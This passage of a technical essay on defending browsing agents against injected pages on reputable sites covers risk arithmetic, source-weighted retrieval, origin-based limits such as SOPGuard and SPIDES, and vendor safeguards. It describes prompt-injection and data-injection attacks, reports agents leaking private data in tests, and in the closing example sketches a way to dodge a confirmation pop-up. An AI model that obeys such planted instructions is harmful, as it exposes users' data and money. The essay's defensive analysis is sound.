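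The agent should therefore check the airline's own site. It should take the address from something the user already has, such as a booking confirmation, or from a record it held before the search. It shouldn't follow a link in the PDF, which could lead to a look-alike domain. The agent can then give the user the number on the airline's contact page, leaving out the PDF's number if it is different.

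The agent doesn't have to determine whether the PDF was injected. A mismatch between its phone number and the one on the airline's site wouldn't prove that it was, since airlines often have different numbers for different countries. A scammer could compromise the airline's site too, but would have to break into that particular site, whereas they could plant a false number on any of thousands of hosts like the university's.

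If the airline's site is down, the agent should tell the user that it couldn't confirm a number. Models may need prompting to do this. When Schuster and colleagues offered "Can't be answered" as a third option, most models still picked one of the two conflicting answers more than half the time, even though they had no information that could settle the question.

### Why the same doubt can allow a summary and rule out a payment

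An agent can act on a page that is probably genuine and still be making a mistake, if the rare bad outcome is bad enough. Let p be the chance that the page is injected, G the gain from acting if it is genuine, and H the harm from acting if it is injected. Acting is worthwhile when the expected gain is larger than the expected harm:

(1 − p) × G > p × H, which is the same as p < G / (G + H)

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a university's summer course and pay the $800 fee. The university is a good authority on its courses, so the page initially had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being injected, but the detector flagged it, which raised the chance to 2%. A summary with a warning is worth $1 to the user, but would do $5 of harm if the page were false. Paying at once saves the user $10 of trouble, but loses the $800 if the payment details belong to a scammer.

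The agent can also check the payment details on the university's main finance pages first. Suppose this check costs 50 cents in time and computing, exposes 90% of frauds, and never rejects a genuine page.

| Action | Result if the page is genuine (98%) | Average result if it is injected (2%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise with a warning | +$1.00 | −$5.00 | +$0.88 |
| Pay at once | +$10.00 | −$800.00 | −$6.20 |
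| Check, then pay if the details match | +$9.50 | −$80.50 | +$7.70 |

With a 2% chance of injection, the agent should write the summary now and check before paying. That chance is below the break-even point for the summary (17%) but above the one for the payment (1.2%). At 88%, even the summary would do more harm than good on average.

The check isn't worth making for the summary alone, because it costs 50 cents and could save at most 10 cents (2% of $5).

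This comparison also helps because the odds calculation relies on a starting chance that nobody knows precisely. After a flag with a ratio of 230, any starting chance above about 1 in 18,000 rules out an immediate payment. Even with the more cautious ratio of 69, the threshold is about 1 in 5,500. An agent that can't tell whether the starting chance was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100 should therefore not pay immediately in either case.

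Answering a question can also be high-stakes. If a user about to take a medicine asks for the maximum daily dose, an answer ten times too high could do far more harm than a lost course fee. The agent should apply at least as strict a limit to that answer as to the payment, even though the answer only reports what a page contains.

### Retrieval methods that weight sources

Some retrieval methods account for the reliability of each source when selecting documents for a model to answer from. These methods improve answers when the unreliable sources look unreliable. Injected pages on reputable sites are harder to handle, because they come from the sources these methods rate as most reliable.

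*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) describes the simplest method, which multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a fixed weight for its type of source, such as 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government, 0.50 for blogs and 0.40 for user posts. In a test with 120 health documents and ten questions, this raised the share of relevant documents among the top five results from 48% to 72%.

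The method did much less to keep out ten misleading documents that the researchers had written to match the questions. Without the weights, these took 16 of the 50 places in the top fives. With the weights they took 14, and for two questions their share went up, even though they received low weights as user posts or AI-generated text. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon acknowledge that an attacker could get round the method by giving misleading text a trusted source label, and they call for signals from the content as well. An attacker who breaks into a real government site would not need to forge the label, because the injected page would get the 0.90 weight given to government sources. If its similarity to the question were 0.8, the page would score 0.72, while the same text posted by a user on a forum would score 0.32.

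Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, combine search rank with a check for agreement between documents:

1. A model answers the question separately from each document. The software drops documents that have no relevant information.
2. A second model compares the answers in pairs and marks those that contradict each other.
3. The software finds the largest set of documents with no contradictions between them. If two sets are the same size, it takes the one with the higher-ranked documents.
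4. The model writes the final answer from that set.

One test gave GPT-4o-mini ten search results for each of 100 questions. Ordinary retrieval answered 77% of the questions correctly without an attack, 49% when the top result contained a prompt injection, and 64% when the tenth result did. The new method answered 76% correctly without an attack, 70% with the injection in the top result, and 76% with it in the tenth.

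For longer lists, the software repeatedly draws small samples of documents, and each document is 10% less likely to be drawn than the one above it. The method therefore protects very well against attacks far down the list and less well against attacks at the top. In tests with 50 documents and the model Mistral-7B, the attacked document reached the final set for 61.4% of questions when it ranked first, 12.3% when it ranked 25th and 0.8% when it ranked last. The system gave the attacker's answer about 22% of the time when the document ranked first and 1% when it ranked last.

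When the attacked document ranked first, two methods that ignore rank did better than Shen and colleagues' method. They accept this because they think it is much harder for an attacker to reach the top of the results than the bottom. That is reasonable for an attacker with a new domain, but spammers break into reputable sites because doing so makes the top easier to reach. A milder preference for the top results made the method slightly more robust when the attacked document ranked first, and slightly less robust when it ranked lower.

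The agreement check provides some protection even when the attacker's document ranks first, as long as most of the other documents are honest. The main mathematical guarantee applies only if the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents. In Zhang and colleagues' study of abused search pages, spam filled the whole first page of results for a few of the phrases. In such cases, the largest group of agreeing documents could be the spam.

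Software can also weight a source by its record. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this without a person checking any facts. The software puts the same factual questions to every source, starts by giving each an equal vote, and provisionally treats the winning answers as true. It then scores each source by how often it agreed with those answers, gives higher-scoring sources a bigger vote, and repeats until the scores settle.

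In one example, the question was when a television series would return. Two sources, with estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, gave November 2018. A third, with an estimated reliability of 0.89, gave November 2017, which was correct, and the weighted vote selected that answer.

The same weighting could let a hacked source outvote accurate ones. Suppose a university has an estimated reliability of 0.95, and three small sites have 0.45 each. The method multiplies each estimate by the number of sources, here four, and subtracts 1 to get that source's votes. The university gets 4 × 0.95 − 1, or 2.8 votes, and each small site gets 0.8. If an intruder plants a false claim on the university's site, the claim wins by 2.8 to 2.4 even when all three small sites have the right answer. Hwang and colleagues calculate reliability in advance, and warn that a good source could suddenly start spreading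 falsehoods after someone hacks its account.

All of these methods could account for compromise by lowering the weight of a suspicious page without changing the weight of its site. For example, a search tool could multiply a page's reliability weight by the chance that the page is genuine. If a government agency's pages start at 0.90, a page with a 2% chance of being injected would keep a weight of 0.88. One with an 88% chance would drop to 0.11, below the 0.30 that Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon give AI-generated text, and the agency's other pages would stay at 0.90. None of the three studies tested this.

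The operator could also define a source more narrowly. Hwang and colleagues leave the definition open, so a source can be a whole news site or a single account. Under a narrower definition, a university's forgotten test server would be judged on its own record rather than the medical school's. However, a new but genuine section of the site would have no record to judge.

### Objections to combining the evidence

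**Signs often have a common cause.** Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each sign adds new information. Suppose a search phrase in the address and a set of near-identical neighbouring pages each appear on 90% of injected pages and 4.5% of genuine ones, so each has a ratio of 20. Multiplying gives 400, which would raise a starting chance of 1 in 1,000 to 29%.

But a university's events database also produces near-identical pages with keywords in their addresses. If half of the genuine pages with the first sign also have the second, the second sign multiplies the odds of injection by only 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8. The combined ratio is then 36, and the chance of injection is 3.5%. Measuring such signs together is safest. Without those measurements, an agent can count all the signs of mass production as one, and multiply again only for a different kind of sign, such as hidden text. An agent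 that counts copied pages as independent support for a claim makes the same error, but becomes too trusting instead of too suspicious.

**Attackers can write text that suits the site.** This is a strong objection to judging only the page, but a weaker one to the combined approach. Suppose attackers adapt their wording so well that the detector catches only 20% of injections instead of 92%, while still wrongly flagging 0.4% of clean pages. A flag is still a serious warning, because it is 50 times as likely on an injected page as on a clean one. But a clean result loses most of its power to reassure. If the starting chance of injection is 3%, a clean result now lowers it only to 2.4%, compared with 0.25% before.

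Liao and colleagues doubt that many spammers could find university or government sites that suit their adverts. But a single false telephone number can fit in easily on a hospital's site. In such cases the agent has to check the claim with the organisation responsible for it, because an injected page, however carefully worded, doesn't change what that organisation has published elsewhere.

**False alarms fall on small and poorly maintained sites.** A neglected site is easier to break into, so it is reasonable to start with more suspicion. But most of its pages are still genuine, and the evidence against them is often weaker. Liao and colleagues' detector was wrong about 9% of the hosts it flagged under endings such as .com, compared with 1.5% under restricted endings, even though a larger share of the .com-type hosts it examined were infected. An agent that used the ratio of 230 everywhere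 would therefore treat many small businesses unfairly.

Fixed source weights have a similar effect. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon give unknown sources a weight of 0.35, so a village clinic's page that matches the question perfectly scores 0.35. A government page with a similarity of only 0.40 scores 0.36 and ranks above it. If the question is about the clinic's opening hours, the clinic's page should rank first, because the clinic knows its own hours best. Hwang and colleagues also object to reputation-based methods because they work poorly for little-known sources and because reputable sources aren't always reliable.

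Judging a site's reputation separately for each subject removes some of this unfairness. It also helps if a flag leads to a check instead of immediate rejection, though agents will still have fewer other pages to check small sites against. Developers should at least measure false alarms separately for small sites, because an overall average could hide them.

Checking takes time. The agreement method that Shen and colleagues propose needs a separate model answer for every document it considers. Hwang and colleagues reduced a similar workload by consulting only the four most reliable sources with relevant information. With 1,000 simulated sources, this took about nine model calls per question instead of 1,000, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. But this saves calls by relying more heavily on the sources with the best records, so one hacked source among the four has more influence than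 it would among a thousand.

A better way to save effort, based on the stakes calculation, is to check only when the result could change what the agent does. Most questions would then need no extra check. When one is needed, visiting the responsible organisation's page is usually a better use of time than more searching. In Shah and Ozgur's artificial webs, GPT-5 once made 162 searches and page reads to put a series of regulatory changes in order, and still got the order wrong. On another question, OpenAI's o1 stopped after ten and reported that the data was incomplete, although several articles contained the answer.

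Shah and Ozgur suggest having software enforce the checks, so that an agent can't skip them the way a person might skip a checklist. For the summer course, the software would hold the payment until the details matched those on the university's finance pages, however confident the model was. They did not test such a rule, and it would work only if the software chose the page to check against without relying on the suspect page.

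## Limits on what an agent may do on any site, trusted or not

A rule that holds a payment until the details match works the same way on a famous university's site as on a stranger's. It works even if the agent misjudges the page, which is useful because an agent is especially likely to misjudge an injected page on a reputable site.

### Believing a page and taking orders from it

An agent must decide how much to believe a page and whether to let the page's text direct its actions. A site's reputation is evidence about how much to believe the page. The argument that reputation should not give a page control over the agent's actions starts with where the agent's power comes from.

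An agent acts with its user's authority. It can send email because the user logged in to a mailbox, and it can pay because the user saved a card. The user should decide how the agent uses that access.

A site doesn't gain any of this authority by being accurate about its subject. A patient can trust everything a hospital publishes online about a medicine's dose without agreeing to give the site access to their email.

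Even a user who wanted to give a site authority to direct their agent couldn't safely do so through the text of its pages, because the agent can't tell who wrote that text. For example, a university might deserve to direct its students' agents, but its own instructions appear under the same name as a PDF uploaded to its forms server by someone who has no such authority.

If all this is right, an agent can treat a page's text as evidence but never as permission to act. A site's better reputation should make the agent more confident in the site's claims, but should not expand what the agent may do. The premise about the hospital is the most open to challenge, since a student might tell an agent to do whatever the enrolment page says. Even then, the agent's authority comes from the student's request and covers only enrolment.

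OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reaches a similar position from experience with attacks on ChatGPT. The most effective attacks now resemble con artists' tricks, so recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will fool the worker, so the company's software caps refunds however honest the customer seems. An attacker needs both a way to influence the agent, which OpenAI calls a source, and something harmful the agent can do, which it calls a sink. Limits on sinks work regardless of the source, even an excellent one such as a hacked university page.

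### When an agent has to follow a page's directions

Agents have to follow some directions on web pages, as when a user asks one to renew a library card. *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT can now operate tabs in which the user is typically already signed in. One task OpenAI suggests is filling out a registration form from an event brief, which requires text from both pages. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists "Completing instructions from emails or web content" among the things Claude may never do. This ban must mean something narrower than its literal wording, which would rule out much form-filling, a task that Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends as a simple one to start with.

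One workable approach is for the agent to treat a page's directions as facts about how the site works. "Enter the date as day, month, year" describes what the form accepts, and the user has already asked the agent to fill in the form. "Email us your tax return to speed up registration" would have the agent send a document the user neither offered nor asked it to send, so the agent should ask first. A harder case is a visa form that asks for a passport scan. The scan may really be required, but the page is the agent's only evidence of that, so the user should decide whether to send one.

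Software documentation is a harder case because installing code is often the whole task. A user who asks an agent to set up a library has authorised it to install that library, but not every package named in a file on the site.

Separating belief from authority does not stop every attack. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes instruction injection from data injection, in which an attacker plants a claim that the user's task depends on. If an intruder has changed the account number on a course page, an agent that obeys only its user will still pay the fee to the intruder. The agent therefore also needs a limit on consequential actions that rest on unverified information. The paper's system asks the user before taking such an action.

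WebMCP is a proposed standard that lets a site offer tools directly to an agent. OpenAI says that in ChatGPT's desktop app, each tool works only on the page that provides it. However, an intruder who controlled a page could presumably offer a tool there too.

### Lists of allowed and blocked domains

A list of allowed domains keeps an agent away from sites that attackers own, which removes many sources of malicious text. If the list also limits where the agent can send data, it stops the agent from posting stolen data to an attacker's server. A blocklist stops visits only to known bad sites.

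Both apply to whole sites, so an injected page on an allowed domain gets through. Long lists make this likely. Suppose an employer allows 50 university domains, and each has a roughly 3% chance of containing injected pages, as Liao and colleagues' survey suggests. If the infections are independent, the chance that at least one domain is infected is 78% (1 − 0.97⁵⁰).

An attacker may not need to break into an allowed site. If the site has an open upload form, the attacker can use it to put a PDF on the allowed domain. Attackers can also post instructions for the agent in a comment box, or use the box to get data out. A misled agent could paste a user's address into a public comment without leaving the list of allowed sites.

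A link can start on a trusted domain and immediately forward the agent elsewhere, so checking only the first address against a list of trusted sites is not enough. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives this as one reason for not relying on such lists. Strict lists also produce many warnings, and people learn to click through them without reading.

OpenAI instead checks the exact address. An attacker can steal data by getting an agent to load an address that contains the user's secret, because the attacker's server records every address requested from it. ChatGPT therefore loads an address automatically only if an independent crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already seen it on the public web. An address containing someone's private email won't be in the crawler's records, so ChatGPT tries another site or warns the user.

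This protects the user's data but doesn't show that the page is trustworthy, as OpenAI points out. SEO spam should pass easily, because spammers want crawlers to find it.

Allowlists work best when they are short and name tools rather than sites to read. Anthropic recommends that organisations with sensitive data use a restrictive allowlist, so that Claude can work only on approved tools. Those tools can still contain text written by strangers, such as a support ticket or an email.

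### The same-origin policy and how agents escape it

Browsers already apply the same-origin policy to every site, whatever its reputation. The policy stops a script on one page from reading data on a page with a different origin. An origin combines a page's scheme (such as http or https), its host and its port (the numbered channel through which the server accepts connections). A script on life.example.edu can't read a user's webmail or pages on medicine.example.edu. The policy therefore separates a forgotten test server from the medical school's site, which a domain allowlist often doesn't. But it doesn't separate an uploaded file from the genuine pages on the same host.

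The same-origin policy restricts scripts. A person may still copy an address from an email and paste it into a shop's form, because the browser treats that as the person's own decision. A browsing agent does the same thing automatically when it reads the email, keeps the text in its history, opens the shop and types the address. The browser doesn't block this because no script has crossed between origins.

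In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how easily an attacker could exploit this. Each agent first did a task on a page with private data, such as a mailbox or bank account, and then a task on another site where the attacker had planted instructions to reveal that data. Most of the pages were synthetic copies of familiar kinds of site. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, wrote the private data into the second site in 99 of 150 runs. Perplexity's Comet, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so in 92 of 150.

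Some leaks happened without an attacker. When a page displayed another site's page in a frame, and the user asked the agent to summarise everything and write the summary into a text box, the agent under test copied private data across every time. The researchers saw no leaks when the two pages were separate and nobody had planted anything.

### A same-origin policy for agents

Wang and colleagues built a system called SOPGuard to restore the rule for agents. It works in four steps:

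1. When the agent reads a page, the software labels the text with the page's origin and stores the label in a database.
2. When the agent writes something new, such as a summary, a model works out which earlier texts it came from. The new text inherits all their labels.
3. When the agent is about to type into a page, the software compares the text's labels with that page's origin.
4. If any label differs, a pop-up names the origins involved and the user approves or denies the action.

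If the agent writes a sentence that combines an order number from a shop with a delivery address from webmail, the sentence carries both labels, so typing it into the shop's form triggers the pop-up. The software could skip the second step and give every new text the labels of everything the agent had read, but it would then interrupt the user constantly.

SOPGuard reduced the leaks to zero in the main tests. Attacks designed to corrupt the labelling were slightly more successful, though the automated ones needed many more attempts. The labelling is the weak part of the design because it relies on the agent's own model, which may be reading the attacker's text while labelling. Labels were accurate with GPT-5.4 and o3, but less accurate with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

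SOPGuard seemed to interfere little with useful work. On four sets of tasks, it made no statistically significant difference to success and added 2% to 6% to the running time. Three of these comparisons are weak evidence, because the agent often failed even without SOPGuard. With GPT-5.4, the agent scored about 33% on Mind2Web without SOPGuard and 32% with it. It completed all 100 harmless tasks involving more than one site, with or without SOPGuard.

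The larger drawback is the demand on the user's attention. Many ordinary tasks move information between sites, such as collecting laptop specifications from several shops into a notes app. Zverev and colleagues built 56 test tasks, and 22 of them needed such transfers. They found that SOPGuard required an average of only 0.22 approvals per completed task but failed to prevent much of the harm.

Their main objection is that dangerous actions can stay within one origin. An agent might copy a user's account details from a shop's site into a public comment there, or follow an instruction in a review to buy something. In their test, 53% to 73% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. The test assumed that the attacker could control everything a model wrote after reading the attacker's text, so the figures measure how well the limits work when the model offers no resistance.

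SPIDES, Zverev and colleagues' alternative, blocked every attack in the same test. Site operators label the parts of a page they vouch for and specify who may see each part. The software replaces untrusted text with placeholders, and the model that chooses the actions sees that text only if it requests it. A second model, which can't act, can process the hidden text. Once the acting model has read untrusted text, the user must approve any consequential action. SPIDES completed 67% to 86% of the harmless tasks and averaged 1.84 approvals per task.

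SPIDES assumes that trusted sites are not compromised. The user keeps a list of sites whose operators they trust, which can start from a public reputation database, and SPIDES trusts any unmarked text on those sites. It would therefore treat an intruder's page on a listed university host as the university's own text, although it would treat the same page as untrusted and hide it on an unlisted site. Zverev and colleagues acknowledge that attacks which alter the page itself undermine their system, and they leave those attacks to other defences.

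### What the developers' safeguards depend on

OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes an agent with its own browser on a remote computer, separate from the user's logins. Anthropic's two guides cover an extension that works inside the user's own Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's design for Gemini, and Google Cloud describes the same checking model and origin limits for Chrome's "auto browse" feature. The table also includes a safeguard OpenAI lists for the agent in Atlas.

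| Safeguard | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of site | Atlas pauses on sensitive sites, such as banks, until the user is watching | No adult or known piracy sites; permission for financial sites | Confirmation before banking and medical sites |
| Sites a task may use | Permission for each new site, or automatic approval from its address | Permission by site in manual mode; employers can set lists | Only origins relevant to the task |
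| Confirmation of actions | Bookings, payments and other commitments | Downloads, authorisations and sensitive data; purchases barred | Purchases, messages and sign-in with saved passwords |
| Separate checks | A second model reviews sign-in requests for phishing | One classifier scans content, another checks actions | A "critic" model checks actions; a classifier scans pages |

Some of these limits depend on a site's reputation. OpenAI's automatic approval checks a site's address and asks the user only if the address seems unsafe, and a university's address probably won't. Anthropic's option to always allow a site is meant for sites the user completely trusts, and its safety advice begins with "Start with trusted sites". That advice helps against throwaway domains but not against a trusted site that has been hacked. Blocking categories of sites has the same weakness, since a university's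 site stays in the education category even after an intruder adds pornography to it.

Google's origin limits depend on a site's relevance to the task, not its reputation. A page containing injected instructions can still be relevant if the user's question leads to its host. The full design separates sites the agent may only read from those where it may also click and type, so that the agent couldn't send data to a site it was only meant to read. Google's first version tracked only the second group.

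Google's critic doesn't depend on reputation either. It receives a description of the proposed action and the user's goal, but no raw page text, so instructions injected into a page can't reach it directly. Anthropic's action classifier also compares each action with what the user asked for. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in its current test got past the full set of safeguards with Claude Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and that 0.3% of attacks did with Fable 5.

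A confirmation prompt can appear on any site, but the user may still rely on the site's reputation when answering it. SOPGuard's pop-up names the origins, and a user who sees a respected university among them may approve without thinking. Wang and colleagues' approach and SPIDES both need the user to decide well, and Zverev and colleagues' evaluation assumed that the user always would.

*Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) argues that software should enforce such limits, rather than leaving them to the model's judgement. Vardanyan, who founded a company that makes a browser agent, considers even a 1% failure rate unacceptable when an agent can reach a user's bank and email. That concern has some basis, since an agent that resists 99% of attacks has an 87% chance of failing at least once in 200 independent attempts. Anthropic's guide prohibits certain actions in every mode, including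 one with no automatic checks on Claude's actions. It doesn't explain whether code or the model's training enforces the bans in that mode, which matters because injected text could sway the model but not the code.

Wang and colleagues tested Perplexity's injection detector, BrowseSafe, on five kinds of page. It missed 41% to 64% of the attacked pages and flagged 7% to 39% of the clean ones. The newer detector in *BrowseSafe++* did far better on its own benchmark.

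OpenAI also offers a much blunter limit, Lockdown Mode, which turns off live browsing and agent mode on every site (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*). TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that it needed a patch after researchers bypassed it with HTML pop-ups.

### One injected page, layer by layer

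Suppose a student is logged in to webmail and asks an agent to find the application deadline for a summer course and email it to a friend, Priya. The search leads to an injected page on one of the university's hosts. The page lists the deadline as 30 June instead of the correct 15 June, and includes an instruction for applicants to forward their latest financial-aid letters to the attacker's address.

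The table shows what each layer would probably do. Nobody has tested this exact case, so the entries follow from how the defences work.

| Layer | The order to forward letters | The false deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist that includes the university | Lets the page through | Lets the page through |
| Injection detector | May catch it, but could miss such a routine request | Has no instruction to find |
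| Check for known addresses | Stops the agent from loading a web address with the letters' text in it, but not from sending an email | No effect |
| SOPGuard | Shows a pop-up | Shows the same pop-up |
| Checker that compares actions with the request | Blocks the email, because the user asked to write to Priya | Approves the email |
| Confirmation before sending | The student can spot a stranger's address | The student doesn't know the right date |
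| Reading the page while logged out | Leaves no mailbox to forward from | No effect |

The attacker's email address and the false deadline both come from the university's page, and the agent types both into webmail. SOPGuard warns each time that data is moving from the university to the mailbox, but the student can't tell from the origins alone which transfer is dangerous. An attacker might avoid the warning about the address by first sending the student an ordinary email, then planting an instruction to reply to it with the letters. Everything the agent typed could then come from the mailbox.

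SPIDES would trust the unmarked page if the student's list covered its host. The university's site is probably on the list, since the student has an account there. If the host were not on the list, SPIDES would hide the text and ask before letting it influence a consequential action.

Logging out is the most reliable protection for the letters, because the agent then can't open or forward them. OpenAI offers a logged-out mode in Atlas. The student would have to use one session to find the date and another to send it. The second session should receive only the date, not the page.

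None of these layers corrects the deadline. The student asked the agent to email Priya the deadline, so a checker that compares the action with the request should approve an email that says 30 June. SPIDES could copy the date into the email without showing it to the model that acts, and Priya would still get the wrong date. Catching the error requires checking the date against another source, such as the admissions office's own page.
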